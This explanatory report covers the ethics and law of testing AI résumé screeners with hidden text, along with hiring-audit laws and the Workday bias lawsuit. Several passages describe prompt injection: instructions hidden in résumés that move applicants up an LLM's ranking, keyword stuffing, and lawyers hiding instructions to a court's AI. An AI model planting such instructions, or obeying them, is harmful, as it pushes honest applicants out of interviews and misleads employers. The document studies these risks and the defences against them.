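Researchers who put hidden text in a fictitious résumé are also testing the security of a system without its owner's consent. No ethics decision or guideline appears to address this case directly, and several of the usual defences are weaker here.

One defence of test applications is that researchers only observe normal hiring decisions and do not lure employers into anything they would not otherwise do. This defence fits injected instructions less well, because they are deliberate attempts to change how the software behaves. Researchers could answer that screeners already receive such text from real applicants. This argument is stronger for hidden keywords than for hidden instructions, which Zhang and colleagues found in only about one résumé in 1,400.

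Employers who treat applicants worse because of their race are breaking the law, whereas an employer whose screening software follows an instruction hidden in a résumé has been tricked, even if it chose the software carelessly. It is therefore harder to argue that the tricked employer has forfeited any protection, although the public still has an interest in the result because honest applicants lose places to people who manipulate their résumés.

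Researchers also have a harder time showing that a live test is necessary, because they can find out whether a model follows an injected instruction without involving an employer. They need a live test only for questions about actual hiring, such as how often hidden text leads to an interview. An ethics board could reasonably ask why answering such questions is worth the extra risk.

The risk to real applicants may be larger than in a test that varies applicants' names. In Baxi and colleagues' experiment, an instruction moved weaker applicants up by an average of 6.5 places with one model, so six or seven others each dropped a place. At a real employer, that could push someone below the point where the recruiter stops reading. Even if the researchers declined the interview within an hour, the recruiter might never go back to the list. Zhang and colleagues avoided live systems for fear of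 such harm.

A recruiter who discovers hidden text in a résumé may become suspicious of other applicants. This could be especially harmful in a study that also varies race, as the Wharton proposal does. Random assignment would put hidden text on the same share of résumés from each group, but an individual recruiter might see it only on résumés with Black-sounding names.

Ethics boards and security researchers have different expectations about disclosure after a study. Correspondence researchers promise anonymity and often tell employers nothing, whereas security researchers normally report a flaw to whoever can fix it. If a study showed that a vendor's screener obeyed hidden instructions, telling no one would leave that vendor's customers exposed. A private report to the vendor could meet both expectations, provided it did not identify individual employers. The German team's reason for silence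 is also weaker here, since a recruiter is less likely to get into trouble over a software fault than over apparent discrimination.

### Website terms and false declarations

Fictitious applicants need email accounts, telephone numbers and addresses, and creating them can break a provider's rules. When Zschirnt reviewed the terms of large email services, Yahoo required accurate user information and Microsoft prohibited false information at sign-up. Google's terms were vaguer. One research team avoided the problem by setting up its own email service.

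Online application forms often ask applicants to confirm that everything they have entered is true, which a researcher sending a test application can't do without lying. In 2016 Zschirnt knew of only two correspondence tests that had used such forms, but many large employers now accept applications only through their own websites.

The most detailed legal analysis that Zschirnt describes comes from Germany, where a research team commissioned a legal opinion before sending any applications. The lawyers concluded that the test was not fraud, because the researchers sought no unlawful gain, and that employers were unlikely to recover the cost of staff time. They also thought that the constitutional protection of scientific freedom covered the method. They considered only ordinary fictitious applications, not ones containing text designed to influence software.

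### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access, a researcher who created a false profile could face prosecution.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered research of this kind in *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then compare the rankings. Wilson already had funding and ethics approval for such projects. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his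 students to prosecution.

The court ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. It reasoned that terms are long, change often and are seldom read, so they give people too little warning of criminal liability. It also said that treating a breach as a crime would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The judge therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected the research.

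The ruling has limits. ZwillGen (2020), a law firm, notes that it does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. The court also said that breaking the terms might still have consequences under civil law. The plan was less deceptive than a correspondence study, because every fictitious profile and job would have carried a statement that it was not real.

The Supreme Court interpreted the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had searched police databases for personal gain (National Law Review, 2020). The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to obtain. It did not decide whether a contract or policy alone can make part of a computer off limits.

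In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, and said that creating fictional accounts on hiring websites is not enough alone to justify charges. WSGR's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) links the policy's limits on charges for violating website terms to the *Van Buren* decision. But the policy only guides prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. The announcement is now in the department's archive, which carries a general warning that its material may be outdated, so researchers would need to check that the policy still applies. According to an article on Mondaq, the policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA.

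It is unclear whether a test of résumé text would count as good-faith security research under the policy. Researchers must work solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and use the results mainly to make the kind of system tested safer. A study that measures how much hidden text helps applicants has a partly different purpose, and it could cause a real applicant to lose an interview.

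None of these authorities covers such a résumé directly. The rules on access seem a poor fit, because anyone may submit an application and the researcher doesn't enter a restricted part of the system. But another part of the CFAA covers people who knowingly send information or commands to a computer and intentionally cause damage, which can include impairing the integrity of data or a system. It is an open question whether an inflated score counts as damage.

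### Safe harbours for AI testing

According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), researchers who test ordinary software benefit from voluntary company promises, established ways to report flaws and the Justice Department's policy, but research on AI safety and trustworthiness lacks comparable protection. Some researchers have therefore asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise that those who test in good faith and follow agreed rules will have legal protection and will not have their accounts suspended.

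US copyright law can also restrict testing, because it forbids bypassing digital locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Copyright Office did not grant an exemption for AI research, which left good-faith researchers without a clear safe harbour. This probably matters little for résumé tests, since submitting a file does not bypass a lock.

The newest proposal is a voluntary framework that HackerOne, a security company, published in January 2026. It sets out how organisations can authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. The framework extends a similar standard for traditional software. Many organisations have adopted that standard since 2022, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

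Such a framework can protect researchers only from organisations that accept it. An application may pass through an employer's website, a vendor's applicant tracking system, a separate screening product and another company's language model. The model developer's permission would not bind the employer, and the employer's permission might not cover the vendor's system. Researchers who choose thousands of openings from a job board would rarely have permission from everyone involved.

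### Testing without deceiving employers

Kessler and colleagues tried out incentivised résumé rating by inviting companies that recruited at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 40 candidates they knew were invented. In return, each company received the résumés of ten real students, chosen to match the preferences its ratings revealed. Companies therefore had a reason to rate honestly and carefully, since doing so would get them more useful résumés.

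Employers rated, from 1 to 10, their interest in each candidate and how likely the candidate was to accept an offer. A callback combines the two, because an employer may not pursue a strong applicant who seems likely to go elsewhere. The ratings also show preferences among very weak and very strong candidates, whereas a callback shows only who passed the employer's cutoff.

The method is less realistic in other ways. A rating is not a hiring decision, and employers may read hypothetical résumés differently from real ones, although the median time of 18 seconds per résumé was within the range of estimates for real screening. The candidates must also suit the jobs. When Kessler and colleagues repeated the experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, many employers needed graduates in particular subjects. There, 33.8% of the résumés received the lowest possible interest rating, compared with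 15.5% at Pennsylvania, and the estimated effect of grades was about an eighth as large. For a test of hidden text, the method's biggest drawback is still that it bypasses the employer's screening software.

If an employer or vendor agrees to a test, the test can include its hiring software, and researchers can keep test applications out of the real competition for interviews. But companies that agree may be more careful or more confident in their products than those that refuse, so the results may make screeners look safer than they usually are. A vendor might also fix known weaknesses before the test or restrict what researchers can publish. Recruiters who know about the test may look for hidden text, but if only their managers know, the recruiters are still deceived.

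Wilson and Mislove's plan is a compromise between a live test and an agreed one. It uses a hiring website's real ranking system, but both the jobs and the candidates are fictitious, so no employer has to assess the applications. It would break the site's terms, and it would not test any software that employers use after candidates leave the site. If an LLM does the ranking, it would also read the statement that a profile is not real, which might change the result.

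Tests on synthetic résumés avoid almost all of these ethical problems because no employer or real applicant takes part, but they are also the least realistic. The experiment by Baxi and colleagues used résumés from a single template and passed them to the model as plain text, so it could not show whether an employer's parser would have removed the added sentence or whether a recruiter would have noticed it.

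### Publishing a method that applicants could copy

Even if an experiment harms no one, its findings can be dual-use, meaning that people can apply them to protect a system or to exploit it. In their ethics statement, Baxi and colleagues acknowledge that their results could encourage more applicants to manipulate résumés and contribute to an arms race with employers. They also warn that people who already face barriers to employment may lose the most, because they may have less access to coaching or AI tools.

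To limit the risk, the researchers tested only two short pieces of text and did not search automatically for more effective wording or explain how to use the method on a real system. They say they focused on when screeners are vulnerable rather than on how to exploit them. The two partly overlap, since the finding that manipulation works best when few people try it is useful to applicants as well as employers. The paper also prints both pieces of text, and the code is public.

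Withholding the wording would probably have achieved little, because applicants were already sharing similar instructions on social media. Employers can also use the published results to test their own screeners. Baxi and colleagues recommend that employers rely less on applicants' descriptions of themselves, extract specific evidence of qualifications and have a person review borderline cases.

A successful field experiment would be harder to publish safely than a laboratory result. Applicants who read a laboratory result learn that a trick worked on a particular model, but they usually can't tell which employers use that model. If a field experiment showed that hidden text won more interviews from real companies, applicants would have a much stronger reason to try it, especially if the researchers named the vulnerable product before its vendor had fixed it.

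## What audit laws require of hiring tools

Employers and vendors can test their own software without deceiving anyone, and some laws require them to. Most of these laws concern discrimination. They require a comparison of how a tool treats different demographic groups, or make employers liable if it treats one group worse. Of the laws discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act also sets a security standard for résumé screeners, and that standard does not apply until December 2027.

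### New York City's annual bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in January 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to help employers choose people. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency, not the vendor, must make sure that a valid audit exists, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers.

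The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer combines an LLM's score with her years of experience and a skills test. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but probably not if the same software's score counts for 30% and the skills test for 40%. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they are covered.

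Screening counts as an employment decision even if a person makes the final choice. However, the law does not cover tools that search a bank of résumés from people who have not applied for a specific job, so it could exclude a system like ManpowerGroup's, which searches a standing pool of candidates.

The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. At a minimum, the auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

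Suppose 400 White and 100 Black applicants apply for a job, and the software advances 120 of the White applicants and 22 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is

0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73.

US federal agencies use a guideline called the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. But a gap of eight points between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. The usual test gives a z-score of 1.59, short of the 1.96 needed at the 5% significance level. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the z-score would be about 5.0. New York requires the auditor to report the ratio in either case and sets no standard for statistical significance. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

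If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the city's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 10% may therefore publish a ratio that is a poor measure of who gets an interview. In the teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied, the group that did best changed with the cutoff.

The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit, with the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A low impact ratio doesn't oblige the employer to change the tool or stop using it, although other laws still prohibit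 discrimination.

Auditors normally use data from real applicants. If there is too little for a statistically significant audit, they may use test data. The city requires only an explanation of where the test data came from, so it could come from the correspondence experiments that Gaebler and colleagues propose as audits.

### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers publish audits. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 in the first six months of enforcement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers as a job applicant would and found audit reports from 18 and notices about the tools from 13.

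The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that their tool did not "substantially assist" a decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it, an ambiguity the study's title refers to.

The city has more power to investigate than a student does, but it has made little use of that power. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The city had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office about possible violations.

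The city relied mainly on complaints, many of which probably never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls went to the wrong place. Even a working hotline would have limited value, because applicants may never learn that software assessed them if the employer posts no notice.

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could show whether an employer gives the software as little weight as it claims. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so stricter enforcement could greatly increase compliance.

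### How pooled data can hide disparities

An audit can follow the rules and still miss large differences between groups. New York allows auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if the employers hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs, each with 100 White and 100 Black applicants. For one job it advances 60 White and 40 Black applicants, and for the other it advances 40 White and 60 Black. Across both jobs it advances 100 from each group, for an impact ratio of 1.00. Within each job, the less favoured group has an impact ratio of 0.67.

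*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Stanford researchers, examined this problem using data on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. It had no power to edit or veto the research.

The pymetrics software assessed applicants through online games intended to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. It was not an LLM and did not read résumés, so hidden text in a résumé could not have affected the score, but the same problem with pooling can arise in audits of any screener.

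Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above 0.80. The researchers also calculated the ratio for each position. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions.

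| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with an adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Black applicants sent about 40,000 applications to the affected positions, and equal selection rates there would have given them 11,513 more recommendations. Even combining positions within a broad occupation hid most of the disparities. Only architecture and engineering still had average ratios below 0.80, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

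The method may slightly exaggerate the number of affected positions because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and that group's lead will sometimes be due to chance. But if chance were the main cause of the adverse impact on Black applicants, Hispanic applicants, who were about as numerous, should have been adversely affected at a similar share of positions, and they were affected at only 0.8%.

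The researchers may have missed some affected positions because only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and positions where fewer than 30 did were excluded. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

The result matters for New York because pymetrics had previously published pooled figures that showed no such disparities. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. She said buyers tend to take an audit "at face value". Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure impact for each position, and argue that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and per-position figures. Smaller samples would make many of the per-position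 ratios less precise, so auditors would also need to report the uncertainty.

An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the same people keep failing. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations from pymetrics's software, more than would be expected if its decisions were independent of each other. If every group has the same proportion of such people, all the impact ratios can still be 1.00. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in data from the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, where the companies probably used a mixture of software and human judgement.

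### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring software as a product and puts most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops the software or sells it under its own name. Employers that use the software also have duties, such as human oversight. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so an American vendor with European customers has to comply.

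Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk systems, including those intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". An LLM that scores or ranks résumés fits that description closely. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for bias, but the Act does not prescribe an impact ratio or any other single measure.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring tests for manipulation. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their use, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's protections must cover inputs designed to make a model produce errors.

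An injected instruction in a résumé seems to fall within this rule, because it exploits a model's failure to separate the employer's instructions from the applicant's text. Keyword stuffing is harder to classify, because applicants are supposed to list their skills, and a system that accepts a false list has arguably made an ordinary accuracy error. Article 15 does not specify which manipulations a provider must test or how many may succeed, so a company could meet the requirement for some attacks and overlook others.

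The provider of an employment system usually does the testing itself, since the Act relies on an internal assessment and not on an outside inspector. The provider registers the system in an EU database and must state its accuracy in the instructions for users, but it need not publish its full test results. Authorities that enforce equality law can request documents from the regulator that supervises the product. An applicant would therefore see less than under New York's law, even though the provider has to test more.

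None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. According to National Law Review, the new date covers AI used in employment. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards matter especially for Article 15 because they could set specific tests for "appropriate" security.

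Many existing products may remain exempt for longer. If a provider puts a screener on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. For systems intended for public authorities, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors of LLM products often replace the underlying model, which can greatly change how easy a screener is to manipulate, as the experiments with injected instructions showed. It is unclear when such a replacement would count as a significant change of design.

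The amendments also make bias testing easier. EU law restricts the use of sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin, but testers may need that data to compare groups. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it for this purpose in exceptional cases. The amendments extend that permission, with the same safeguards, to employers that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI.

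### Colorado, California and Illinois

These three US states have taken different approaches to AI in hiring, but none requires New York's yearly calculation of impact ratios.

Colorado's AI law of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, is the most like an audit law. As enacted, it requires developers and users of high-risk AI, including AI that makes or substantially influences hiring decisions, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. An employer must assess the system's effects every year, itself or through a contractor, and publish a statement about the systems it uses and how it manages the risks. Small employers are exempt from some of these duties. The law does not specifically require tests for manipulated inputs. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. This description follows the 2024 text, so employers would need to check for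 later amendments before relying on it.

California's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations, effective 1 October 2025, that apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring decisions, including those an agent makes for an employer. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. The regulations do not require a bias test, but a court may consider whether an employer ran one, how good it was and how the employer responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test for discrimination, but not for hidden text.

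An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if the effect is discriminatory, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. Employers must tell people when they use AI for these decisions, but the amendment does not require them to conduct an audit or publish results. An older Illinois law requires employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state, but only if they rely entirely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person.

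### The Workday lawsuit

Lawsuits can also force companies to produce evidence about their hiring tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a California federal court in 2023, job applicants allege that software from Workday, a large vendor of HR systems, discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability. The applicants seek to hold the vendor liable, whereas New York's law makes employers responsible for the audit.

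Much of the case depends on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory in effect even if nobody intended it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an order in April 2025 directing federal agencies to stop using this theory in civil rights enforcement. The order did not stop private lawsuits. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants over 40 to be notified of the age claim and join it. She reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

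On 22 June 2026 Lin denied most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people in other states who applied for jobs outside California, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that Lin found the link to California strong enough at this stage because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. In July she refused to let the company immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

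The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue Workday as a group. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs sought class-action status in September. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises both filings. Workday says that employers made the decisions, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

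Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Most applications fail with or without AI, so applicants would report rejection or silence from both groups of employers even if the features lowered some people's chances. A useful comparison would need the success rates of similar applicants in each group.

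A New York audit would have done little to help the people in the case's age group, because the required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over did not include it.

One of the disputed features compares a résumé with the job posting, and keyword stuffing is meant to exploit that kind of comparison. But the reported claims are about discrimination, so a ruling on them would not establish whether an applicant could raise the match score by adding text.

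### Group outcomes and resistance to manipulation

A duty to measure group outcomes is not a duty to test security. In the example with 400 White and 100 Black applicants, suppose that hidden text gets another 3% of each group through the screener. The software now advances 132 White and 25 Black applicants, and the impact ratio is

0.25 / 0.33 = 0.76.

The ratio has risen from 0.73, so the tool looks slightly fairer even though 15 people have tricked it. If applicants from one group used hidden text more often, the ratio could move further in either direction. The auditor would see that selection rates had changed but not that added text was the cause.

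Conversely, a screener that ignores every injected instruction can still favour one group, so an employer needs separate evidence on each question.

| Law | Who must act | What they must test | Who tests | What becomes public | Does it cover manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor, every year | A summary with rates and impact ratios | No |
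| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 | Mainly providers | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and bias in data | Usually the provider | A database entry, but not full test results | Yes, in general terms |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Developers and employers | Risk of discrimination | The employer or a contractor, every year | A statement about systems and risks | Not specifically |
| California, 2025 regulations | Employers and their agents | No compulsory test, but testing can count as evidence | Whoever the employer chooses | No test results | No |
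| Illinois, 2026 amendment | Employers | No compulsory test | Nobody specified | No test results, only notice to those affected | No |

Critics of New York's law have focused on its coverage, its enforcement and the pooling of data. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that legislators consider giving independent researchers a right of access to hiring algorithms, as the EU does for very large online platforms. Such access could help researchers who now face legal uncertainty when they test a system from outside, but the proposal is about discrimination and repeated rejection, not manipulation.

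*AI Prompt Injections*, by the law firm Mintz, comes closest to arguing for testing both bias and manipulation. It describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to the court's AI in a petition, and warns employers that applicants can do the same. It advises them to test screening tools regularly for "biased or manipulated outcomes" and keep records, which could matter if someone later challenges a hiring decision. It also suggests asking vendors how they detect hidden text. Mintz offers this as good practice and does not propose adding such tests to the audits the law already requires.
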